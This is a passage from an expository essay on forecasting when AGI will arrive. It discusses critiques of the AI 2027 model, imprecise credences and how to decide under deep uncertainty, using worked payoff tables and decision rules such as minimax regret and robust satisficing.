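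This shows that people need an opinion about the date, but not that they need a model, because an intuitive guess would also let them decide about law school. Lifland accepts this and considers intuition alone reasonable when a decision isn't important enough to justify more work. So the useful comparison is between intuition alone and intuition combined with a model, and he and Kokotajlo say the combination is better.

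Their own experience is mixed evidence for that. At one stage the earlier model put a superhuman coder in December 2028, and Lifland moved his personal median to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In December 2025 he thought his adjusted date looked more accurate than the model's. He also moved the new model's date later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for the same reason. Kokotajlo had a strong feeling that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model, and his dates moved later. Within a year both men had moved their forecasts much earlier again. Kokotajlo's intuition may have been a better guide than the model in this case.

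Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, accepted most of titotal's technical points but thought the practical advice one-sided. She argued that doing nothing is also a bet, usually on the assumption that staying in one's present job is right, and that far more people ignore AI than overreact to it. When she looked for life decisions that people had based on *AI 2027*, she found career changes, extra saving, and delays in starting a PhD, buying a house or having children. She considered all of these sensible hedges that would do no irreversible damage if AGI came late. But at least one of them could, since some people who postpone having children will be unable to have them later. Her broader point that inaction also needs a justification holds, but it doesn't show that a particular model justifies acting.

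Ma also points out that if AGI is close, people must act quickly, but they need a good model to know whether it is close. A good model takes time to build and test, and by the time it is ready, it may be too late to act. This is a strong reason to act on weaker evidence than a physicist would accept. But urgency doesn't make the available model any better, and a model whose output has no connection to the real date is useless however urgent the decision is. How strong that connection must be depends on the decision, as the cost-loss test showed.

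In a long exchange among readers of the critique, one asked which less shoddy model people should use instead. Another, Gregory Lewis, answered that titotal's argument points towards a wide collection of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, with very little weight on the one from *AI 2027*. The six curves in titotal's critique can illustrate the effect of such weighting. With Lifland's threshold, two of them reach a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and four by the end of 2031, so equal weights give chances of 33% and 67%. If the two fastest curves get 5% each and the others share the rest equally, the chances fall to 10% and 55%.

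A collection of curves like this represents the range of possibilities more accurately than a single curve. It also lets readers see that most of the difference for 2027 comes from the weights, which are a matter of judgement. But it only protects against errors that the curves don't share. All six measure progress by METR's time horizon. If success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to whether AI can replace engineers, they could all be wrong together, as all of Cotra's biological comparisons were when better methods arrived faster than she expected.

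A forecaster can also justifiably decline to give a number. A LessWrong commenter who used to write market forecasts recalled a 2015 request to estimate how much carbon fibre carmakers would buy in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. He persuaded his employers that no estimate would help anyone make a decision, and instead gave them a chart of possible developments and how to respond to each. His report was still a kind of model because it showed what depended on what, and it left out only the number, which would have misled people. The range for AGI over the next few decades is usually much narrower, so the case for leaving out the number is weaker, but a client might still learn more from the chart.

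### Models as persuasion

Another participant in the exchange flatly denied that a shoddy model is better than none, and gave two examples. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union's economy would overtake that of the United States. *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, linked high government debt to low growth, which helped politicians across Europe justify spending cuts. Other researchers later found that its spreadsheet had left some countries out of an average, and the argument looked much less convincing once they corrected this and other problems.

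Samuelson's forecasts were wrong, but that alone doesn't make them worse than the guesses people would otherwise have made. The debt paper better illustrates how a model can be worse than none even when its numbers are no worse than intuition, because people trust a calculation more than the opinion behind it. If the paper did harm, it did so by making the case for spending cuts that people already wanted look like a research finding. A politician who had only said that debt felt too high would have won fewer arguments.

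*AI 2027* carried the same risk. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and its authors spoke at Harvard and at OpenAI. In the scenario's first footnote, quoted in the discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, they wrote that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario's timeline. On the website, they also called predicting superhuman AI impossible and compared the project to military war games about Taiwan, which can prepare officers for a war without predicting its course. But supporters sometimes cited the length of the background research as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and Lifland accepts that people could read too much into that length.

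The team first set AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time, which he had reached through general arguments and a very crude version of the second method. They built the full model later, while they were writing the story. It wasn't independent evidence for the date, because people who already expected AGI around 2027 had chosen many of its inputs, and they might have chosen others if the answer had come out at 2045. Kokotajlo did move his median to 2028 largely because of the model, but a reader should still have given it less weight than its charts and simulations suggested, and treated it mainly as a check that the team's opinion was consistent with some plausible assumptions.

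A plain warning would have helped readers do that. When a critic on LessWrong suggested one, Lifland agreed that the forecast's dependence on the authors' choices wasn't stated prominently enough. But he noted that it included results from three sets of forecasters, one with a median of 2032, so readers could see that different choices led to different dates. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared that people unused to such forecasts would then dismiss a model he considered informative, though he admitted that this might be a rationalisation.

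## Should the estimate be a range of probabilities?

The six curves in titotal's critique give a 10% or 33% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, depending on how a reader weights them. A reader with no good reason to prefer one set of weights could still choose one and average the curves into a single broad distribution. Or she could leave the weights open and give the whole range from 10% to 33% as her credence. Either way, she admits her ignorance, but the two approaches can lead to different decisions.

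### Ord's case for one broad distribution

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues for a single broad distribution because well-informed people have disagreed about AGI for years. He says that anyone with a narrow timeline must think her equally capable peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does, even though they do about half the time. Those peers also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence they bring. Many of them hold broad distributions themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different median dates for the automation of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach.

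A mixture, which averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date, can still give some dates too little probability. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and another is sure of a date between 2045 and 2050. Their mixture gives 2037 no probability, but a reader who concludes from the disagreement that neither expert really knows should give that year some.

Ord gives a good argument against narrow timelines. It doesn't show that the result should be a single distribution, because the reader still has to decide how much to trust each forecaster. She could trust them all equally, but she may have no better reason to do that than to trust one of them twice as much as the others.

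### Keeping every probability the evidence allows

Several philosophers and statisticians think that in such cases she shouldn't choose a single probability. The philosopher Adam Elga disagrees in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), but gives an example of such a case. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and the case has no symmetry that would suggest an answer. An answer of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. A range, such as 10% to 80%, may seem better.

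A belief of this kind is called an imprecise credence. It is usually represented as a set of probability distributions, none favoured over the others, and the range is the spread of the probabilities they give for one event. James Joyce says the set should contain every distribution "that the evidence does not exclude". Peter Walley holds that beliefs should be indeterminate where there is little evidence, and regards lack of evidence as the most important source of imprecision. Isaac Levi thinks that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for someone who has thought about the question clearly and calmly. All three think that even a being with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on 54% given the same evidence.

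A single probability can be reasonable even when there is little evidence. Elga points out that hardly anyone knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is clearly about the right probability that it was.

Imprecision is also different from breadth. Ord's own distribution is broad, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, but it is precise because it puts exactly 50% on arrival by 2038. Someone with an imprecise credence might say that her median lies anywhere from 2033 to 2050 and that she has no best guess within those years. She can still make many definite statements. For example, if every distribution in her set puts the chance of AGI by 2100 above 50%, she can say that AGI is more likely than not to arrive this century.

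### Torn between two medians

Anthony DiGiovanni applied this view to AGI in 2025, during the online discussion of the *AI 2027* model. Defenders of the model had pointed out that forecasts often include intuitive estimates and are still often useful, as superforecasters' are. DiGiovanni answered that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it. People who forecast elections learn within months how they did, but nobody has had any feedback about AGI itself. The subject is also unusually complex, and informed people still disagree about it. He saw no reason to expect intuitions formed under these conditions to be accurate to within a few percentage points or a few years.

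DiGiovanni considers a modeller who thinks the median for some input should be 40, or perhaps 50. If she can't find a reason to favour either, or finds reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger, he advises her to keep both values and everything between them. She can still exclude other values. For example, DiGiovanni thinks AI is progressing fast enough to make 2060 an unreasonable median for AGI when the alternative is 2030. He trusts that intuition only because he has read a lot of research on timelines and because cautious projections of AI progress support it. A newcomer with a vague feeling that 2060 is too late wouldn't be justified in ruling it out.

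One reader objected that this was an argument against having probabilities for any unprecedented event. The reader said that forecasters have coped reasonably well with increasingly unusual questions, and that a set of probabilities isn't a probability, just as a range of numbers isn't a number. DiGiovanni replied that he did want probabilistic beliefs, only less precise ones, and that the range should widen gradually as events become less like anything in the past. Successful forecasts show that people can be somewhat accurate in some subjects, but not how accurate they can be about AGI.

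One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* fully agreed that nobody could pin down the model's inputs. He said the model was worth building mainly because it gave people a new framework for thinking about timelines and explained the team's reasoning more openly than words alone would have. DiGiovanni found this puzzling. He thought that if the team believed in ranges, publishing precise distributions only as illustrations would mislead readers. He would have preferred a quantitative forecast that reported ranges.

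The model's later history supports his view of how large the problem is. The team's median estimate of when a superhuman coder would arrive moved by about four years in 2025, and nearly all of that change came from further thought rather than new evidence. Giving a range of several years for the median would have prepared readers for the change. Ranges could also explain why AI researchers give different dates when a survey words the question differently, since people who hold a range could easily answer from different parts of it.

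However, someone has to choose the endpoints of a range too. DiGiovanni would exclude 2060 and include 2030, but he admits that he can't give exact rules for how much precision is too much. It is hard to see what evidence would show whether 2048 belongs in the range. A forecaster who doubts whether to say 37% or 41% may be just as unsure whether her range starts at 18% or 23%. Some philosophers answer that the endpoints should be vague. Vague endpoints probably match how people think, but they make the range harder to use in a calculation.

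### What a range does to a decision

The company in the earlier example can pay $10 million to prepare for AGI or risk losing $40 million, so it should prepare if the chance of AGI by 2035 is above 25%. If its managers have an imprecise credence of 20% to 60%, they can't decide by expected cost alone. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $8 million at 20%, which is less than the cost of preparing, and $24 million at 60%, which is more.

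Walley and others have proposed a rule called maximality, which forbids an option only if a single alternative does better under every probability in the set. Both of the managers' options pass this test, so they may choose either. Levi's rule starts with a stricter requirement, that an option must be best under at least one of the probabilities. Both options meet this too. The two rules can permit different options when a compromise is available. Suppose the company could also pay $5 million for a half-measure that would cut the loss from $40 million to $22 million.

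| Option | Expected cost at 20% | At 25% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $8.0m | $10.0m | $24.0m |
| Half-measure | $9.4m | $10.5m | $18.2m |
| Prepare fully | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |

The half-measure isn't the best option at any probability, so Levi's rule forbids it. Maximality allows it because the half-measure beats full preparation at 20% and beats doing nothing at 60%.

Another rule compares the options by their worst expected value anywhere in the range. The worst expected costs are $24 million for doing nothing, $18.2 million for the half-measure and $10 million for preparing fully, so the managers should prepare fully. This rule always gives them an answer, but a pessimistic one. If preparing cost $20 million and the half-measure weren't available, they should still prepare, since $20 million is less than $24 million. Yet they should turn down an investment that costs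 $9 million and pays $30 million if AGI arrives by 2035, because at 20% it would lose $3 million on average. No single probability would justify both decisions, since preparing at that price is worth the money only above 50% and refusing the investment makes sense only below 30%.

Maximality has the opposite weakness, since it gives no guidance in the cases people argue about. Ord describes a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as though it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Maximality wouldn't justify the mayor's choice, because the mayor has a precise probability. But it would let a government with a credence of 20% to 60% cite the 20% whenever a precaution was inconvenient, and the 60% when it wanted the money for something else.

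A manager who follows Ord can do better here without claiming to know much, because she doesn't need to be sure that the forecasters deserve equal trust. If one says 20% and another says 60%, her average falls below 25% only if she gives the second less than an eighth of the weight. She may have no idea whether that weight should be 40% or 70% and still be confident that it should be at least an eighth. That is a good reason to prepare, but maximality ignores it, because under that rule only agreement among the probabilities matters, however implausible the dissenting ones are.

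As with Davidson's range of estimates, all of this matters only when the threshold falls inside the range.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks the trouble with decisions shows that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. He imagines offering someone two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows in advance that both bets will be offered, learns nothing about the event between them and cares only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

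Government programmes can have the same structure. Suppose a fast programme and a slow one cost $10 million each. The fast one is worth $25 million if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise, while the slow one is worth $25 million only if AGI doesn't arrive by then. The slow programme is bet A and the fast one is bet B, with millions of dollars in place of dollars. The table shows the expected gains at 10% and 80%, the two ends of Elga's range.

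| Choice | If AGI arrives by 2035 | If it doesn't | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programme (bet A) | −$10m | +$15m | +$12.5m | −$5m |
| Fast programme (bet B) | +$15m | −$10m | −$7.5m | +$10m |
| Both | +$5m | +$5m | +$5m | +$5m |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If *p* is the probability of AGI by 2035, the slow programme has an expected gain of 15 − 25*p* and the fast one 25*p* − 10. The slow one is worth having when *p* is below 60% and the fast one when *p* is above 40%, so at least one is worth having at any precise probability. But if a government with a credence of 10% to 80% considers them one at a time, maximality permits it to refuse each one. The worst-case rule requires it to refuse both, since each could have a negative expected gain. Elga says that such pairs of bets exist for any imprecise credence, however narrow.

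Elga then considers ways to repair the rules. People could bet as though their probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. They would then value a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at exactly $45, but anyone who thinks the evidence is too poor for an exact probability should find an exact price just as odd. In his published corrections, he adds that the rule is worse than he first thought, because Sarah Moss had shown that it doesn't always make people bet like someone with a precise probability. Alternatively, each choice could narrow the range, so that someone who refuses A ends up with 60% to 80% and then accepts B. But that would mean putting on a rain poncho should make a person more confident that it will rain.

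The most natural fix is to look ahead and compare whole plans. Taking both bets beats refusing both on every probability in the range, so a sensible person with that range wouldn't plan to refuse both. But she might plan to take only B, which maximality allows. After she refuses A and is offered B, her range for the event hasn't changed, so by her own rule B is optional again. To avoid refusing both, she has to treat B as compulsory because she refused a bet that is no longer on offer. Someone with a precise credence never has this problem, because if she had good reason to refuse A, her probability is at least 60%, which makes B clearly attractive.

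Elga doesn't think making a plan gives her a reason to keep it. She cares only about money, and B pays the same whether or not anyone offered her A. He says that, without further explanation, a rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. He gives the same answer to people who say that each refusal is rational but refusing both isn't.

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. He saw no obligation to use the same probability for two separate choices, and Elga concedes that he has no further argument against this and can only invite readers to picture the case vividly. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not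 Be Sharp*, also defends imprecise credences, and notes that precise ones have serious difficulties of their own in representing someone who has no opinion. According to *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022), the philosopher Jennifer Carr takes a middle position, holding that people may have precise credences even when their evidence is imprecise.

Elga's objection is strong against an ideal person who decides everything one step at a time, but much weaker against real institutions, because a government can put both programmes in one budget and have no later choice to get wrong. The example is a good reason to assess precautions against early and late AGI together, since separate committees could each defensibly reject one programme and leave the country with neither.

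Elga requires each perfectly rational person to have one exact probability, but he doesn't say that the evidence always supports the same one for everybody. Two forecasters who say 20% and 60% could both be rational. His argument is also about perfect reasoners, while part of DiGiovanni's complaint is that human intuitions about AGI are unreliable. Someone could agree with Elga about ideal reasoners and still doubt that her own estimate is accurate to the percentage point.

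### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni later developed a more ambitious argument from what he calls unawareness. People don't know how likely various outcomes are, and they also haven't thought of many outcomes at all and have only a hazy idea of others. They can reserve some probability for "something else", but they can't say how good or bad it would be. If someone wants to benefit everybody, including people in the distant future, the consequences she hasn't imagined could outweigh the ones she has considered. The expected values of her options then become ranges so wide that no option is better than another on every member of the set.

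According to Vasco Grilo (2026), the conclusion is that there is "no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action over another". He isn't worried by it because it relies on imprecise probabilities, which he and Elga consider irrational. Elga's argument from two bets is not a secure basis for dismissing the conclusion, because many philosophers reject its assumptions.

The argument is weaker against estimates of arrival dates than against ambitious plans for the distant future. AGI will either arrive by 2035 or not, so nobody can have overlooked a third outcome. People may well have overlooked some of the ways it could arrive, such as through a discovery as unexpected as X-rays, which is a reason to widen the range. But the company with $40 million at stake is concerned only with its own losses over a few years, so outcomes that nobody has imagined matter much less to it than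 to a charity that wants to know whether an AI safety law will make the next thousand years better.

### When news widens the range

Imprecise credences have another strange property, called dilation, in which learning the answer to a question widens a person's range whatever the answer is. Suppose the managers all put the chance of AGI by 2035 at exactly 40%. They also agree that AI companies' revenue has a 50% chance of doubling next year. But they can't decide whether doubled revenue would show that AI was becoming capable of real work or that the companies had given up research on general systems to sell narrow products. Their set therefore contains one probability distribution for each reading.

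| Reading of a doubling in revenue | Chance of AGI before the news | If revenue doubles | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of growing ability | 40% | 64% | 16% |
| Sign of a turn to narrow products | 40% | 16% | 64% |

In each row the two later figures average 40%, as the rules of probability require. But the managers hold both rows at once, so their credence will become 16% to 64% whichever way the news turns out, and they know this beforehand.

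This can make free information harmful. Suppose that preparing costs $20 million, the potential loss is still $40 million and partial preparation isn't possible. At 40%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $16 million, so the managers wouldn't prepare today. Once they have seen the revenue figures, the expected cost of doing nothing could be as high as 64% of $40 million, or $25.6 million, so they will prepare under the worst-case rule. They can predict this before reading the figures. By their current estimate, reading them will lead to spending $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $16 million, so they should be willing to pay almost $4 million not to read them. Good's theorem guarantees that this never happens to a person with precise credences who meets its conditions.

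Defenders of imprecise credences can say that the wider range honestly describes the managers' beliefs. The managers agreed on 40% but disagreed about what revenue shows, and the news revealed the disagreement. That is a fair account of their beliefs, but it doesn't justify paying to stay ignorant. The managers would do better to decide now, while they agree on 40%, and keep to the decision. But that again means sticking to a plan, and Elga says a rational person has no reason to do that for its own sake.

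Something similar can happen with real evidence about AGI. Naam and the AI Futures forecasters drew nearly opposite conclusions from the progress of 2026, and someone who took both seriously could have ended the year with a wider range than she started with. Usually, though, people agree on which direction the evidence points and disagree about how much it should move the estimate. In those cases, evidence that AGI will arrive sooner should raise both ends of the range.

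### Do the extra digits help?

In 2018, Friedman, Zeckhauser and three colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project into coarse groups, like those behind phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely", and found that accuracy consistently fell. The forecasters' finer distinctions therefore contained information, which suggests that intuitions about the future are more precise than DiGiovanni suspects. Scott Alexander, in *Probabilities Don't Describe Your Level Of Information, And Don't Have To*, also rejects the idea that people who give a percentage are claiming more precision than they can justify.

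Those forecasts were about geopolitical events, and most of the questions resolved within six months. The participants could learn from their results, feedback that DiGiovanni says is missing for AGI. So the study shows that people can make fine distinctions on questions where they get practice, but it doesn't show whether anyone can tell a 37% chance of AGI by 2035 from a 41% chance.

Rounding would probably make little difference to AGI forecasts. An error in a stated probability raises the expected Brier score by its square. Rounding well-calibrated forecasts to the nearest ten points therefore adds about 0.0008 on average, if the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an AGI forecaster's probability is typically 20 points away from what the evidence supports, that error already adds 0.04, about 50 times as much. Giving the last digit does no harm, but a change from 37% to 41%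 is too small to treat as news.

The study also doesn't test imprecise credences directly, because a rounded forecast is still a single number. A range of 20% to 60% has no single Brier score. If AGI arrives by 2035, the score could be anything from 0.16 to 0.64, depending on which probability the scorer picks. Ranges also let a forecaster avoid ever being wrong by always saying "0% to 100%". Forecasters who prefer ranges could deal with this by also publishing a single number for scoring and saying how far it could move before they felt they had changed their minds.

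## How should one act when the date cannot be predicted?

A government that puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at anywhere from 20% to 60% still has to decide how to prepare. The usual approach is to settle on a forecast and look for the best response to it. People who don't trust any forecast can instead start with a plan and ask which futures would make it fail.

### Testing a plan against many futures

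Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described this approach in a 2003 book for RAND and called it robust decision making. They wanted a plan that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems as complicated as climate change.

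*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the method's four steps with a water agency in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on pumping more groundwater and recycling much more wastewater, and it ignored climate change.

The people involved first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. The agency counted its plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including that of water shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate.

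Analysts then ran a computer model of the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and other factors. The plan failed in 120 of them.

In the third step, they search the results for what the failures have in common. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. The plan failed when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imports more than expected.

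Finally, they compare ways of fixing the weakness. If the agency kept its plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling too far behind demand, and acted if it was, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and storage, which left 25 failures. Making every improvement at the start would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out. Analysts can put the revised plan through the same four steps again.

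Nobody had to agree on the probability of a drier climate, and the plan won support even from customers who doubted that the climate was changing.

The method can also show which unknowns a decision depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 factors and found that two largely determined whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay for none of the uninsured losses, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that the two bodies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other share.

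Robust decision making is harder to apply to AGI. The water agency had a computer model of its supplies, but nobody has a comparable model of what a safety law or research programme would achieve once AGI existed. Analysts must also decide which futures to include. Hardly any plan would work if AGI arrived next week, so a government that required plans to work in that case would reject nearly all of them. If it excludes that case as too unlikely, it has made a rough probability judgement.

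### Early, late and in between

Suppose a government can choose among three plans. A crash programme does the most good if AGI arrives early, a slow build-up of expertise and institutions does the most good if it arrives late, and a mixed plan does fairly well in both cases. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between what it achieves and what the best plan for that future would have achieved.

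| Plan | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Slow build-up | 10 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Mixed plan | 60 | 75 | 40 | 25 | 40 |

The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is the mixed plan, which the government can identify without assigning a probability to early arrival.

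It could instead choose the plan with the highest expected payoff. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives early, the expected payoffs are

- crash programme: 30 + 70*p*
- slow build-up: 100 − 90*p*
- mixed plan: 75 − 15*p*.

The mixed plan beats the slow build-up when *p* is above 33% and the crash programme when *p* is below 53%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 35% or 50% can therefore agree on the plan. Somewhat outside that range, the mixed plan is no longer the best choice, but it isn't disastrous. At 20% its expected payoff is 72, against 82 for the slow build-up, and at 70% it is 64.5, against 79 for the crash programme.

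### Good enough in most futures

A planner might not care about regret and want only to make a good result as secure as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. They call this robust satisficing, using the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best.

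*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) compares robust satisficing with a rule that M. K. Starr proposed in 1966. Starr's rule is to choose the plan that is best under the largest share of all possible probabilities. Robust satisficing can use the same probabilities but is based on the share under which each plan is good enough. The table applies both rules to the government's choice, counting an expected payoff of at least 60 as good enough.

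| Plan | Values of *p* for which it is best | Values of *p* for which it is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 53% to 100% | 43% to 100% |
| Slow build-up | 0% to 33% | 0% to 44% |
| Mixed plan | 33% to 53% | 0% to 100% |

Starr's rule selects the crash programme, which is best for 47% of the possible values. Robust satisficing selects the mixed plan, which is good enough for all of them.

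Mogensen and Thorstad treat the probabilities as voters. Under Starr's rule, each probability counts as a vote for the plan that is best at that probability, so similar plans can split the vote. Suppose the crash programme comes in two versions, one worth 100 if AGI is early and 30 if it is late, the other worth 102 and 25. The original version is then best only when the probability of early AGI is between 53% and 71%, and the new one is best above that. Neither gets more than 29% of the votes, so the slow build-up, at the opposite extreme, wins with 33%, even though the crash programme was the most popular plan before the slight variation was added. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so adding a near-copy does not split the vote.

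This advantage depends on using a fixed standard for "good enough". RAND's analysts usually look for low regret instead, and a plan's regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose someone proposes an all-out programme that is worth 160 if AGI is early and nothing if it is late. The mixed plan's regret if AGI is early rises from 40 to 100, while the crash programme's greatest regret remains 70. Minimax regret now selects the crash programme, even though nobody has learned anything about AGI and the all-out programme itself isn't selected.

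Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that irrelevant options shouldn't change the result. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the Earth became uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret.

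A fixed standard also has a weakness, because somebody must choose it. If the government raises its standard from 60 to 70, the mixed plan is good enough only when *p* is 33% or less, and the crash programme is good enough when *p* is 57% or more. The crash programme now meets the standard over a larger share of the values, so robust satisficing selects it instead.

Robust satisficing may also rely on hidden probabilities. Judging a plan by the share of values of *p*, from 0% to 100%, for which it is good enough seems to treat every value as equally plausible. Anyone who believed that should give AGI a 50% chance of arriving early, because 50% is the average of those values. The method would then depend on an exact credence, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

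Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply, though they doubt everyone will accept it. If the evidence supports a set of probabilities and none of them is the correct one, the share of them under which a plan is worth choosing isn't the probability of anything. This reply doesn't apply when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. The water plan failed in 120 of 200 cases, but that 60% depends on which cases the analysts tried. If they had included more dry ones, the plan would have failed more often.

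There is also little direct evidence that robust satisficing leads to better results over decades. The tools for it are too new, and the studies that Mogensen and Thorstad mention examine how decision-makers use and perceive those tools.

### When the compromise is a bad one

Now suppose the mixed plan is worth only 40 if AGI is early and 45 if it is late, perhaps because neither half gets enough money to work properly. Its regrets are then 60 and 55. It is still the minimax regret choice, because the greatest regret is 70 for the crash programme and 90 for the slow build-up.

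But no probability makes this plan best. Its expected payoff is never above 45, while the better of the two extreme plans always has an expected payoff of at least 60.6. The government would do better to choose between the extreme plans by tossing a coin, which gives an average of (100 + 10)/2 = 55 rather than 40 if AGI is early, and (30 + 100)/2 = 65 rather than 45 if it is late.

The coin toss is better only on average, since the government could still get a payoff of 10. If the payoffs were sums of money, a cautious government might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 40. But if they measure how good each outcome is, they already account for that caution. The government may also be able to divide its budget. If half a crash programme and half a slow build-up each achieved half as much as the full version, it would get 55 or 65 without a coin toss.

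Planners can therefore check any compromise by adding an even split between the extremes to the list of options and comparing the two. Minimax regret would then rule out the 40/45 plan, because the split has regrets of 45 and 35, but not the original 60/75 plan, whose largest regret is 40.

Michelle Ma, who defended acting on the *AI 2027* forecast, doubts that good compromises exist in AI governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might enter state politics or make allies in the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build expertise in a federal agency. Ma worries that anyone who tries to hedge between these plans will do badly whether AGI arrives early or late.

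The two versions of the mixed plan show that this depends on the payoffs. Her worry is strongest for one person's career, because half a career on a path may achieve less than half as much as a full one. An organisation with 100 staff can assign 50 to each path, and all of them can commit fully. But some choices are hard to divide even for an organisation, since it can't easily court an administration and campaign against it at the same time.

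The government's example can also be used to test Lifland's claim that people can't plan for extreme uncertainty without at least a vague distribution. Suppose "early" means within ten years. His forecaster who spreads AGI's arrival evenly over the next 1,000 years gives early arrival a 1% chance, so for her the slow build-up is worth 99.1 and the original mixed plan 74.9. Someone who takes company leaders' forecasts seriously might say 45%, which makes the mixed plan best. Under minimax regret, both would choose the mixed plan, and the first forecaster would give up about 24 points to protect against an early arrival she considers very unlikely.

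So Lifland is right about choices like this one. A planner needs to know roughly how likely early arrival is, although "between a third and a half" is precise enough here. The planner can do without a probability only if one plan does at least as well as every alternative in every future.

### Spreading the work

In his essay for Forethought, Ord proposes that everyone trying to make the arrival of AGI go well should hedge by dividing their work between preparing for early and late arrival. He thinks early arrival should get somewhat more of that work than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

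A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on one kind of work adds the same amount of good as the doubling before. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, and a doubling is worth *k* times as much for early-arrival work as for late-arrival work, the best share of the budget for early arrival is

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

When the probability *p* is 20% and *k* is 1, the share is also 20%. If lack of preparation makes *k* equal to 2, the share rises to 33%.

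The result isn't very sensitive to *p*. If the right credence was 30%, the best share would have been 46%. A funder who had used 20%, and therefore spent 33%, would have done as badly as one who lost about 3.5% of the money and divided the rest perfectly. Small errors about the date matter little when a budget is easy to divide and each extra dollar does less good than the last.

Ord believes that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may focus too much on that possibility and neglect projects that take years to produce results. His examples of such projects include Giving What We Can, which he founded with William MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities and which now has more than 10,000 members. He also mentions the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying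 to start ten years ago and which now employs hundreds of people. Many new organisations and fields come to nothing, so these successes show only that slow projects can achieve a great deal. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time after they took AGI timelines into account.

Hedging also affects which slow projects are worth doing. If AGI arrives in 2035, different politicians and companies may be in charge, and US restrictions on chip exports might have helped China by giving it 13 years to build its own chip industry. Ord therefore advises people planning for late arrival to depend less on the details of today's politics, and to avoid statements that will discredit them if AGI takes longer than expected.

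In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Protecting hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks would probably qualify, since criminals already attack them. Governments can adopt such policies without first resolving disagreements about AGI.

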